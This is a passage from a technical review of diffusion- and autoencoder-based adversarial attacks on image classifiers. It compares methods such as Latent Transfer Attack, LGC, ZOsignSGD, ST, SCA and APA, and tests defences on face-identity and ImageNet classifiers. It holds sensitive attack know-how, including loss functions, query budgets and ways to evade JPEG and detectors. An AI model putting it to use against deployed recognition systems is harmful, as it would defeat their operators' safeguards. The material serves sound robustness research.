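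With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, HAM fooled nine other networks 66.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for ACA and 60.4% for DiffAttack. These rates include the roughly 12% of images, on average, that the networks got wrong without any attack. HAM doesn't reliably beat ACA, which led 62.3% to 56.1% with Inception V3 as the surrogate. HAM's clearer advantage is that its images stay much closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of about 0.2 instead of 0.7.

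### Attacking only the autoencoder

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the diffusion process altogether. They take the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5, encode the photograph, and adjust the code $z$ until the decoded image fools a surrogate $f_s$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\text{CE}\big(f_s(\tau(\mathcal{D}(z))),y\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ReLU}\big(|\mathcal{D}(z)_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big).$$

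The first term rewards a wrong label after $\tau$, a random resize and crop. Averaging over four such transforms at each step stops the attack from depending on one exact image size. The second term penalises any colour value that moves further than $\epsilon=16/255$ from the original, with $\lambda=10$. The attack runs for 150 steps and slightly blurs the change to the code every ten steps, which removes small artefacts.

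The images usually fool networks other than the surrogate they were made with. Across eight networks, excluding the surrogate, the average success rate was 89% when the surrogate was ResNet-50 and 98% when it was VGG16. DiffAttack reached 46% with ResNet-50 in the same test. Shaar and colleagues attribute the high transfer rates to the decoder, which turns small changes in the latent code into smooth, broad changes in the picture. Different kinds of network are more likely to share a weakness to these changes than to fine noise.

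But the attack doesn't always stay within its pixel budget. If every colour value stayed within 16/255 of the original, the PSNR could not be lower than 20 log₁₀(255/16), or 24.05 decibels. The attack's average PSNR is 22.26, so at least some of the images must exceed the budget. The penalty is too weak to prevent this. Pushing every value 4/255 over the limit adds only 0.16 to the loss, while halving the surrogate's probability for the correct label lowers it by 0.69. The autoencoder is partly responsible, since encoding and decoding a photograph without attacking it already reduces PSNR to 25.98. Even so, comparisons with pixel attacks that strictly obey the same budget unfairly favour this method.

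People also noticed the changes. Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants single images and asked whether each was original or modified. Participants judged 91.5% of the clean photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of those from the Latent Transfer Attack. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that the study is tiny, but the 38-point gap between the two attacks is hard to dismiss.

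Their ablation shows the same trade-off. These results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the average success rates include it:

| Version | Average ASR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 0.118 | 34.57 |
| Optimise the code, no other parts | 96.8% | 0.369 | 122.08 |
| Add random resizing and the pixel penalty | 98.2% | 0.381 | 127.95 |
| Add smoothing as well (the full attack) | 89.9% | 0.235 | 96.91 |

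Smoothing lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points and reduces the LPIPS distance by well over a third. Random resizing, which the paper calls the main reason the attack transfers, raises the success rate by only about one point, from 97%.

### Searching with labels alone

A label usually doesn't change when the image changes slightly, so decision-based attacks search along the decision boundary, where tiny changes do flip it. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) is a standard method:

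1. Start with an image that already has a wrong label.
2. Move it towards the original by repeatedly halving the gap, until it sits on the boundary.
3. Take $N$ small random steps $u_k$ from that point and query the label each time. Set $\phi_k=+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. The average

$$\hat n\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_k\,u_k$$

   then points roughly away from the region with the correct label.

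4. Step in that direction, move back towards the original until reaching the boundary again, and repeat.

The attack starts with an image that the classifier already mislabels, so its success rate provides very little information. It uses its queries to make that image look more like the original.

Latent-HSJA runs this search on the latent code of StyleGAN2, a GAN. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack can reach a chosen wrong label in under 20,000 queries. The GAN can't reproduce the original photograph exactly, which limits how close the search can get to it.

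Latent Geometric Chords (LGC) removes most of that limit with a simple trick. It encodes the photograph $x_0$ as $z_s$, searches for an altered code $z$, and adds only the *difference* between the two decoded images to the original:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s).$$

Here $G$ is the decoder. If the decoder blurs both images in the same way, the blur cancels out. If the code is unchanged, the result is exactly the original photograph.

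LGC also replaces the straight step in HSJA with a search along a semicircle between $z_s$ and the current boundary point. If the boundary point is at distance $d$ from $z_s$, moving along the semicircle by an angle $\psi$, measured at $z_s$, reduces the distance to $d\cos\psi$. A 30-degree move therefore reduces it by 13%, and no move along the curve can increase it. Round $t$ uses $30\sqrt t$ queries to estimate the direction, so 1,000 queries allow at most 13 rounds.

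Khine and colleagues compared the two attacks on faces. The table gives the average LPIPS distance from the original:

| Queries | Identity, Latent-HSJA | Identity, LGC | Gender, Latent-HSJA | Gender, LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.119 | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| 3,000 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 0.061 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Latent-HSJA levels off with more queries, as one would expect if reconstruction errors limited how far it could improve, while LGC keeps improving. Khine and colleagues write that LGC performs better at every query budget, but by LPIPS it does worse on gender at 1,000 queries.

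I think their theoretical explanation is mathematically wrong. They argue that using differences between decoded images expands the search from $k$ dimensions, the length of the code, to as many as $2k$. That would require both codes to vary, but the algorithm fixes $z_s$, so the search still has only $k$ dimensions. The trick works because it shifts the set of images the decoder can produce so that it includes the original photograph.

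The targeted version may also need more than labels. When its starting image doesn't have the intended label, LGC adjusts the code by gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss to "guarantee adversarial validity". Only the target classifier's gradients could come close to guaranteeing that, and a label-only attacker doesn't have them. Khine and colleagues don't specify which classifier supplies the loss. This could affect the identity results, which come from targeted attacks.

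LGC uses an autoencoder based on VGG16 rather than a diffusion model, but Khine and colleagues plan to adapt it to latent diffusion models. It is also barely semantic in the narrow sense. On ImageNet, images from its untargeted attack had an SSIM above 0.99 after 5,000 queries, so a person probably couldn't name anything that had changed.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

Probabilities are much more informative than labels, because they show whether a small change helped even when the label stays the same. Chen and colleagues use them to estimate the gradient that a white-box attack would compute at each denoising step. Their method works like this:

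1. Invert the photograph through the last 5 of 20 DDIM steps, using Stable Diffusion 2.0, and adjust the empty prompt so that the model can rebuild it.
2. Decode slightly different versions of the latent, send them to the target, and use the returned probabilities to estimate a helpful direction.
3. Shift the latent in that direction, changing each number by at most 0.1.
4. Denoise by one step, with the correct class name as the prompt, and return to step 2. Stop after updating the fully denoised latent.

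This makes six rounds of queries, one before each of the five denoising steps and one at the end. Each round allows up to $Q$ queries, so the limit is $6Q$ per image, or 720 when $Q=120$.

The quantity to increase is the log-probability of the most likely wrong label, $S(x)=\ln p_f(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x)$, and the attack picks that label afresh at every query. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of increasing it. The best, ZOsignSGD, nudges the latent in $q$ random directions $u_k$ and records how much each nudge helps:

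$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k .$$

It then keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number in the latent up or down by the same amount.

Suppose the latent had just two numbers, the wrong label had a probability of 10%, and $\eta$ were 0.05. A nudge along (1, −0.5) raises the probability to 11%, so its weight is (ln 0.11 − ln 0.10)/0.05 = 1.91. A nudge along (0.4, 1.2) lowers it to 9.5%, which gives a weight of −1.03. The weighted sum is (1.50, −2.19), so the attack increases the first number and decreases the second. (Dividing by $q$ doesn't affect the signs.)

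The attack uses only 30 directions for each gradient estimate, while the latent has thousands of numbers. For a 224 × 224 image, the latent would be a 28 × 28 grid with four channels, and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient should be only about 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. This is good enough because the attack changes thousands of numbers at once, so a slight bias in the right direction adds up.

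The other five methods differ mainly in how much of the latent they change per query:

| Method | What each query tests | Accuracy left, 360 queries | Accuracy left, 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | A random nudge to the whole latent | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | One of a pair of opposite nudges | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | Flipping the direction of a block of numbers | 22.5% | 14.3% |
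| Bandits | A nudge around a running estimate of the gradient | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square | A random square patch | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | A single number | 79.6% | 70.8% |

SimBA does badly because a few hundred queries cover only a small part of the latent.

With 720 queries, ZOsignSGD reduced the eleven classifiers' average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. APA-GC, the strongest transfer attack, reduced it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. Unattacked photographs have an FID of 57.8, so ZOsignSGD raised FID by 1.8 points and APA-GC by 14.2. LPIPS was also lower for ZOsignSGD, at 0.107 compared with 0.220 for APA-GC. Repeating ZOsignSGD with three random seeds changed the average accuracy by only a few tenths of a point.

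This is a strong result, but the two attackers have different access. APA-GC never queries the target, while the score-based attack queries it up to 720 times per image. APA-GC's figure is also an average over all available surrogates, whereas a real attacker could pick the best one or combine several. Khine and colleagues point out that commercial services typically return only labels, in which case the score-based attack can't run.

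### Using the prompt as part of the attack

Putting the correct class name in the prompt helps the diffusion model rebuild the photograph, but also pulls the picture back towards the correct label. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of making the prompt help the attacker.

*Adaptive-target guidance* asks the diffusion model for a little of the wrong class. At each step, one extra query finds the target's most likely wrong label, and the attack adds a second guidance term for that class:

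$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{true}}-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{wrong}}-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

The three $\epsilon$ terms are the network's noise predictions with the empty prompt, the true class and the wrong class. If the target classifier assigns some probability to "setter" for an image of a spaniel, the diffusion model makes the dog slightly more like a setter. With $s=2.5$, this cut average accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1% at $Q=120$, but raised FID from 59.6 to 67.4.

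Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance can add features of the competing class, but they didn't ask people to label the images, so some of the extra successes may not be real.

*Target-search guidance* keeps the true class and searches for a small change to its text embedding. It nudges the embedding in $Q=60$ random directions, checks the target classifier's probabilities for each resulting estimate of the clean image, and takes one step in the best direction. This cut accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID by only 0.7.

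That improvement takes 665 queries instead of 360. Using 720 queries on the latent alone gives 12.1%, with a slightly better FID. The search helps the weaker methods more, bringing SimBA down to 55.0%, compared with 70.8% when the extra queries go to the latent.

Either kind of guidance alone lowers accuracy much less than changing the latent does. ResNet-50's accuracy was 85.2% with only adaptive-target guidance, 67.9% with only target-search guidance, and 20.8% with only changes to the latent. Adding either guidance method to the latent changes lowered it to about 14%.

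### How the settings affect the attack

Chen and colleagues varied the unguided attack's settings one at a time from a baseline of a 0.1 latent bound, five inverted steps and 60 queries per round. The accuracies are averages over ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer.

| Setting | Change | Maximum queries per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent bound | 0.02 to 0.1 | 360 throughout | 78.9% to 22.4% |
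| Inverted steps | 1 to 9 | 120 to 600 | 45.8% to 18.3% |
| Queries per round | 30 to 240 | 180 to 1,440 | 53.9% to 7.4% |

Raising the latent bound above 0.1 brought no further gain. Extra queries help more when added to each round than when used for additional rounds. Nine steps with 60 queries per round used 600 queries in total and reduced accuracy to 18.3%, while five steps with 120 per round used 720 and reduced it to about 12%. FID stayed between 57.7 and 60.8 in all these tests.

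Spreading the queries over the denoising process also makes the attack stronger and faster. In another test, Chen and colleagues used all 360 queries on the first latent and ran the remaining denoising steps for every query. ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 21.8% when the queries were spread out, and the attack took 39.8 seconds per image instead of 6.4. The FID was about a point better, probably because the attack changed the latent only once.

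Finally, they adapted Latent-HSJA to the same diffusion model and tested it on ResNet-50. The classifier's accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, so the attack apparently got worse with more queries. This happened because its images sit almost exactly on the decision boundary, and rounding their colours to save them as 8-bit files pushes many of them back to the correct label. An attacker could avoid most of this by rounding each image before querying the classifier, or by stopping slightly past the boundary. The score-based attack reduced accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries and may well be the better method, but this comparison mostly reflects the effect of rounding.

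## What limits fidelity, and how much image quality does an attack cost?

The loss of image quality depends mostly on the attacker's access and on the task. On the face-identity test, Semantic Transformation (ST) reaches an FID of about 37 with the classifier's gradients and about 95 without them. Against a gender classifier, the corresponding FIDs are about 98 and 235. Most of this damage seems unnecessary, because other attacks have fooled face classifiers with changes that people would barely notice.

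### Three sources of damage

Let $x$ be the original photograph and $x_{\text{rec}}$ the model's reconstruction of it before any attack. Let $x_b$ be the mislabelled image closest to that reconstruction, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the image that the attack actually produces. For any distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x_{\text{adv}})\le d(x,x_{\text{rec}})+d(x_{\text{rec}},x_b)+d(x_b,x_{\text{adv}}).$$

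The first term is error from inversion and the autoencoder, the second is the change needed to cross the decision boundary, and the third is any unnecessary change the attack made. The total can be smaller than the sum of the three terms, because an edit may undo part of the reconstruction error. Nobody seems to have measured all three on the same images, so the estimates below come from separate experiments.

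**Reconstruction error.** Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, rebuilt 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 before attacking them. (This Jiang did not write the pixel-space study.) The average SSIM was only 0.85, even though they had first tuned the model to each photograph. Classifiers' error rate rose only from 6.83% to 7.60%, so reconstruction caused few additional misclassifications despite the large loss of similarity.

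Their strongest attack lowered SSIM to 0.69. Reconstruction alone accounts for roughly half of that loss (0.15 of 0.31), though this is an estimate because the attack used only 10 inversion steps and the reconstruction test may have used more. The proportion was similar in the autoencoder attack by Shaar and colleagues, where encoding and decoding alone produced an LPIPS of 0.118, half of the full attack's 0.235. Kim and colleagues used a pixel-space model, which has no autoencoder, but their reconstructed faces still had an LPIPS of about 0.1.

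The change needed to cross a classifier's decision boundary can be tiny. Given 10,000 queries, the label-only attack LGC fooled an identity classifier at an average LPIPS of 0.003 and a gender classifier at 0.010. The score-based attack of Chen and colleagues cut average ImageNet accuracy to 12% and raised FID by only 1.8 points. These figures are upper limits on the necessary change, since a better search might find an adversarial image closer to the original. They don't show that a *semantic* change can be this small. An attacker who wants a visible edit, such as one to a nose, must accept a larger distance.

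ST gives a rough measure of the unwanted changes an attack makes. When it tunes both the noise and the weights, its FID on face identity is 58 points higher with a surrogate's gradients than with the target's. The diffusion model, photographs and target are the same in both cases, so most of the gap must come from changes that weren't needed to flip the label, though attacking Inception also inflates the surrogate version's score. Latent Masking (LM) makes another kind of unwanted change when its edits spill outside the mask.

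An attack can also damage the generator's output instead of finding a weakness in the classifier. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack which optimises through the whole sampler may find an input that makes the diffusion model generate the wrong thing. The classifier is then correct not to give the image its intended label, because the image no longer shows what it should.

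SD-NAE, an attack that edits the embedding of the class name in a Stable Diffusion prompt, can change the subject of an image. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows it turning a hamster into a person, a monarch butterfly into a tiger, and a fountain into a forest. The researchers checked the images by hand and counted only those that still resembled the original class. SD-NAE succeeded on 44% of these, and on 0% when it had to produce one particular wrong label.

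Haque and colleagues' own version reached 79%, but did so by adding an ordinary pixel attack to the generated image. Without momentum (a running sum of past gradients), raising the pixel budget from 0 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 44% to 89% and produced visible artefacts. They call their chosen budget of 0.2 imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as their algorithm implies, that budget lets every colour value move by a fifth of its range, which people could easily notice. They also tested budgets up to 2.0, twice the full range on that scale, so the experiments may have used different units.

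Hu and colleagues propose a compromise between backpropagating through every sampling step and using a crude one-step estimate. At each step, their sampler roughly estimates the finished image in one to four large steps and uses that estimate to compute the attack's gradient. It also runs an unattacked copy of the sampler alongside and limits the distance between the two, which directly restricts unwanted changes.

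### The attacks compared on faces

Wang and colleagues tested all of these attacks on the same identity classifier:

| Attack | What it uses from a classifier | ASR | FID | KID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two sets of real photographs) | – | – | 30.67 | 0.000 | – |
| ST, noise only | Target's gradients | 100% | 37.93 | 0.014 | 37.1 |
| ST, noise and weights | Target's gradients | 99.4% | 36.66 | 0.006 | 30.8 |
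| LM, six versions | Target's gradients and scores | 98.8–99.8% | 64.4–67.1 | 0.014–0.016 | 18.9–27.5 |
| AttAttack, age | Target's gradients | 71.8% | 48.92 | 0.018 | 49.7 |
| ST, noise and weights | Surrogate's gradients, target's labels | 100% | 94.36 | 0.066 | 65.0 |
| LatentHSJA | Target's labels | 100% | 83.52 | 0.046 | 45.9 |

An attacker with the target's gradients can choose between ST, which has the best image quality, and LM, which is faster. AttAttack is slower than both and fails more than a quarter of the time.

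Without those gradients, ST only matches LatentHSJA's success rate, and it has worse FID and KID and takes longer, even though LatentHSJA runs on a reduced query budget. But black-box ST needs few queries, averaging about 12 iterations per image while LatentHSJA makes 1,000 queries. This matters if the target limits or charges for queries.

### Is Latent Masking really worse than tuning the noise?

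LM and noise-only ST have almost the same KID, about 0.014, but LM's FID is around 27 points higher. AttAttack has a better FID than LM but a slightly worse KID.

Small-sample bias may explain part of the 27-point gap between LM and ST, because it cancels more for ST if the reference set was the original photographs. If it cancelled completely for ST and not at all for LM, subtracting the clean-image control from LM's score would leave about 34, slightly below ST's 38. The bias probably cancels partly for LM too, because LM keeps most of each source photograph, but the corrected gap could still be much smaller than 27 points.

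The two scores also respond differently to the same change. Suppose an attack leaves the average features alone and changes only how much they vary. For uncorrelated features, FID adds up the squared differences in standard deviation, while the main matching part of KID adds up the squared differences in *variance*. Compare these two cases:

| Change in standard deviation | Contribution to FID | Squared differences in variance |
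|---|---|---|
| One feature, from 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 25 features, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The two count equally toward FID, but the second hardly affects KID. So LM might be changing many features that normally vary little from face to face, such as faint texture, which would raise its FID without raising its KID.

These results therefore don't establish that LM's faces look less real than those from noise-only ST, or that the two are equally good, because a tie on one score with no error bars is weak evidence. The evidence that ST beats LM is much stronger when ST also tunes the weights, since it then scores clearly better on both measures. Comparing both attacks with a third, unrelated set of photographs would remove the problem with the reference set. Per-image LPIPS would show which attack stays closer to the originals.

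### The gender test

The good results on identity don't carry over to gender. In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues report the following for a ResNet-18 gender classifier with 98.4% accuracy:

| Attack | ASR | FID | KID | Average iterations or queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentHSJA | 100% | 28.64 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 45.8 |
| AttAttack, age | 34.2% | 72.99 | 0.029 | 373.2 | 94.4 |
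| AttAttack, six attributes | 85.8% | 96.31 | 0.060 | 78.9 | 26.1 |
| White-box ST, noise only | 76.3% | 115.58 | 0.051 | 30.6 | 168.3 |
| White-box ST, weights only | 78.2% | 102.29 | 0.024 | 16.2 | 90.9 |
| White-box ST, both | 78.2% | 98.19 | 0.023 | 16.1 | 91.0 |
| Black-box ST, weights only | 96.8% | 226.81 | 0.116 | 26.0 | 137.5 |
| Black-box ST, both | 97.4% | 235.45 | 0.119 | 26.0 | 137.6 |

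White-box ST fails on more than one face in five and takes about three times as long as on identity. The black-box version succeeds more often, but probably because it ruins many of the faces. LatentHSJA had one of the worst FID scores on identity but has the best here by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues publish no LM scores for this test and don't explain the result.

The most obvious explanation is that an identity attack can push a face towards any of 306 wrong labels, while a gender attack has only one. The gender classifier's boundary may also be farther from a typical face, because its dataset has 30,000 photographs for two labels, whereas the identity classifier had only about 14 training photographs per person.

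This fits the black-box results well. A badly damaged face could easily keep its correct gender label, since there are only two, but is unlikely to keep its correct identity label out of 307, so the attack on gender has to run longer. Black-box ST took about 12 iterations on identity and 26 on gender. AttAttack with the age attribute also did much worse on gender (34.2%) than on identity (71.8%).

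But a distant decision boundary can't be the main reason for ST's poor image quality. LatentHSJA, using only the classifier's labels, fooled the gender classifier on every image with a lower FID than the clean-image control, so there are evidently good adversarial images that ST fails to find.

Gender may be easier than identity for LatentHSJA to attack because of the mislabelled photograph it starts from. If the attack must keep that photograph's exact label, as in the original targeted version, an identity search is limited to faces that the classifier assigns to one particular person, whereas a gender search can use any face classified as the other gender. Khine and colleagues found the same pattern at 1,000 queries, where LatentHSJA's LPIPS on gender was less than half its LPIPS on identity.

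The weak starting gradient in ST's loss could explain the slow progress. If the gender classifier is 99.99% sure about the photograph and 99.98% sure about the reconstruction, the gradient on its raw score is only 0.0001. The LPIPS term would then dominate the first updates and pull the picture back towards the original. This would explain failed attacks, but it would also leave the images almost unchanged, and an FID near 100 suggests that they changed a lot.

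A mismatch between the draft and the final image would explain both. If the label flips for the 15-step draft but not for the final image, the loss keeps pushing on a draft that has already succeeded, which is when it pushes hardest. The damage could then grow until the final image's label also flips or the loop reaches its limit. Recording both labels at every iteration would show whether this happens.

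Failed attacks may also distort the FID. When ST runs out of iterations, it still returns the last image. With a success rate of 78.2%, about 109 of 500 images would be failures, and they would have gone through the most updates. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the FID includes them. But failures can't explain the black-box FID, because that attack almost always succeeded.

### SCA: storing the photograph in the noise

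Pan and colleagues designed their attack, SCA, to reduce both reconstruction error and unwanted changes. DDIM inversion tries to store the whole photograph in the starting latent, so a small change there can alter anything. SCA stores much of the photograph in the random noise that the sampler adds along the way, and then leaves that noise alone. It works like this:

1. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, writes a detailed caption of the photograph, which guides all the later steps.
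2. The attack makes a noisy version $x_t$ of the photograph at every noise level, using fresh, independent noise each time.
3. For each neighbouring pair, it works out what random noise the sampler would have needed to get from one to the other:

$$z_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

4. It keeps every $z_t$ fixed and changes only the starting latent $x_T$, by at most 0.1 per number, to raise a surrogate's loss.

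Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the sampler's prediction before it adds noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise. Suppose one number in $x_{t-1}$ should be 0.50, the prediction is 0.44 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1. Then $z_t$ is 0.6, and replaying the step gives 0.44 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.50. The step is exact no matter how bad the prediction is. Pan and colleagues call the reconstruction perfect, which is true only of the latents, because the autoencoder still loses some detail.

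The stored noise also limits how far the image drifts from the original. Each $x_t$ has its own independent noise, so the $z_t$ values are larger than ordinary sampling noise and strongly encode the photograph. When the attack changes $x_T$, the fixed noise keeps pushing the picture back towards the original layout.

SCA uses a fast sampler with 10 to 20 steps. To avoid backpropagating through it, the attack makes small random changes to $x_T$ and measures how the final image changes. With ViT-B as the surrogate, this fooled four other classifiers 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for a common shortcut that treats the whole sampler as a simple rescaling.

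| | ACA | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer success, average over four surrogates | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| LPIPS from the original (lower is better) | 0.597 | 0.136 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| PSNR (higher is better) | 11.0 dB | 20.6 dB |
| Seconds per image | 125.3 | 9.9 |

SCA is a clear improvement on ACA because it fools classifiers other than the surrogate just as often, with much smaller changes and in less than a tenth of the time. The published averages show SCA three to four points ahead in success rate only because they include its results against the surrogate and exclude ACA's. The figures in the first row exclude those results for both attacks.

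The evidence for the effect of captions is thinner, because Pan and colleagues illustrate it with only one photograph, of a coffee cup. With a short caption, the picture drifted from the original. With a detailed one, it stayed close. With no caption, it barely changed and the attack failed. They suggest that having no caption constrained the picture too strongly, which is odd because the caption is supposed to provide the constraint.

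### APA: consistency first, then the attack

Preference alignment usually means tuning an image generator to make pictures people like by rewarding it for good ones. Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to an attacker, who prefers pictures that both match the original and fool classifiers. These two preferences conflict because damaging the picture is an easy way to fool a classifier. Their attack, APA, handles them in two stages.

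The first stage fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph alone, using the ordinary denoising loss. It trains only a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network. Afterwards, noise added to the starting latent changes the picture much less.

The second stage inverts the photograph into a starting latent, then changes that latent to raise a surrogate's loss on the finished picture. It makes ten updates of 0.04 to each number in the latent, with a total limit of 0.4. APA also adjusts the last ten denoising steps with the surrogate's gradients. To avoid relying too much on one surrogate, it averages the finished picture with estimates from earlier steps, then randomly resizes, pads and brightens the result before classifying it.

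APA-SG uses the rescaling shortcut for gradients. APA-GC computes them properly and saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. APA-GC-P also computes them properly but changes the prompt embedding instead of the latent. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Attack | Transfer success | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA-SG | 75.3% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
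| APA-GC | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| APA-GC-P | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

All three versions of APA beat ACA in every column, so APA eases the trade-off between attack strength and image quality, though it doesn't remove it. Switching from the latent to the prompt cuts LPIPS by more than half but lowers transfer success by 26 points. Applying the surrogate's gradients to more denoising steps makes the attack stronger and the images worse.

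To test the two-stage design, Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version that replaced the LoRA with a penalty, $\lambda\|z_0-\bar z_0\|_2$, subtracted from the attack's reward. Here $z_0$ and $\bar z_0$ are the autoencoder latents of the original and attacked images. As $\lambda$ increased, SSIM rose and the success rate fell. The two-stage version achieved a better trade-off between SSIM and success rate.

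However, most of APA's attack strength comes from parts other than the LoRA. With the LoRA but without the extra guidance or the averaging, its transfer success rate was 48.3%, below ACA's 59.5%. Adding guidance alone raised this to 54.9%, averaging alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%. Proper gradients then added nearly 13 points. Preserving the image probably weakens the attack by itself, but the other components more than make up for it.

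Aesthetic scores would not measure the damage from any of these attacks, because a generator can make a picture prettier while making it less faithful to the original. On NIMA, a network that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, the original photographs scored 4.99, the unattacked reconstructions 5.13, ACA's images 5.38 and APA-GC's 5.39. Pan and colleagues saw the same effect and note that the training data for such networks includes many retouched photographs.

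### Why FID scores from different papers don't form a ranking

An FID score depends on the attack, but also on the photographs, the number of images, the reference set and the image processing. ST's attacked faces have an FID of about 37, while the *unattacked* ImageNet photographs in Chen and colleagues' test have 57.8, so a combined ranking would put the attacked faces ahead of real photographs. *SemDiff*'s best face score, 19.77, is also below the 30.67 for real faces in the ST experiments, but the two studies used different numbers of images.

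Subtracting each paper's clean score wouldn't fix this, because the small-sample bias varies with the images and the reference set.

Per-image scores have similar problems. Jiang and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.37 for ACA, Chen and colleagues report 0.386, Pan and colleagues report 0.597, and the paper that introduced HAM reports about 0.7. The Jiang and Pan tests used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Different surrogates or settings for ACA could explain part of the gap between them, but the two papers report different NIMA scores even for the clean photographs, 4.99 and 5.15.

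The scores also differ in direction between the two papers. The colour attack cAdv's LPIPS rises from 0.15 in the APA paper to 0.27 in the SCA paper, while Natural Color Fool's falls from 0.40 to 0.32. No single correction factor could reconcile the two sets of scores, so SCA's 0.136 and APA-GC's 0.23 don't show which attack is more faithful. Comparing them would require running both attacks on the same photographs, with the same surrogate and scoring code.

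## Do defences stop these images?

Defences stop only some of these images. JPEG compression restores the correct label on about a third of the images from black-box Semantic Transformation (ST), and the best of several purifiers recovered 38% of images from another latent-space attack. Most defences are designed for small pixel changes, which a filter can smooth away or a classifier can learn to ignore. A semantic edit is often too large for either method to work, and it looks like part of the picture.

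### Simple image processing

JPEG compression stores the finest detail in a picture least precisely, and blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Both weaken fine, noise-like changes but barely alter larger ones, such as a reshaped nose.

Wang and colleagues processed images from the version of black-box ST that tunes both the noise and the weights, then ran the face-identity classifier again:

| Processing | Accuracy, unattacked photographs | Accuracy, attacked images | Attacked as a share of unattacked |
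|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG | 100% | 32.8% | 33% |
| Gaussian blur | 52.2% | 14.6% | 28% |
| Defocus blur | 95.4% | 21.8% | 23% |
| Brightness change | 100% | 5.8% | 6% |

The paper's conclusion that the attack survives is fair for the brightness change, but JPEG compression undoes about a third of the attack without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

They also point out that Gaussian blur lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs by 47.8 points but changed accuracy on attacked ones by only 14.6. The smaller change isn't evidence of a robust attack, because a blur that makes half of the ordinary faces unrecognisable to the classifier can't be expected to restore the correct label on many attacked ones. The last column allows for this, and by that measure Gaussian blur does nearly as well as JPEG.

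The choice of test images also favours the attack. Black-box ST visibly deforms faces, and large deformations easily survive compression. White-box ST makes much smaller edits, so processing would probably undo more of them, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing this for white-box ST or Latent Masking.

Dai and colleagues tested *SemDiff*, which adjusts named attributes, against JPEG compression at quality 75. Its success rate against a ResNet-50 fell from 98.8% to 71.3%, while the rate for AdvDiff, which shifts the noise latents, fell from 99.1% to 50.1%. They argue that AdvDiff's changes resemble ordinary pixel noise, so compression removes more of them. That is plausible, but *SemDiff* may also have benefited from its attributes for general ImageNet pictures, which include fog and three kinds of blur. Compression has little fine detail to remove from a blurry picture.

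### Detectors

A detector is meant to reject an attacked image instead of repairing it. One detector, feature squeezing, simplifies the picture, for example by reducing each colour channel to 32 levels and smoothing small patches, and then compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions. A big difference suggests an attack, because a fragile pixel pattern stops working when the picture is simplified. But if a visible feature fools the classifier, the simplified picture probably still contains it, and the two outputs agree.

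Dai and colleagues also tried SRNet, a neural network that learns to separate attacked images from clean ones. They fine-tuned it on examples from all the attacks in the test. The table shows the attacks' success rates with each detector in place:

| Attack | Feature squeezing, ResNet-50 | Feature squeezing, ViT | SRNet, ResNet-50 | SRNet, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 60.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
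| AdvDiffuser | 58.3% | 52.4% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| GAN attack | 70.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 49.6% |
| SemDiff | 81.4% | 73.9% | 56.2% | 54.7% |

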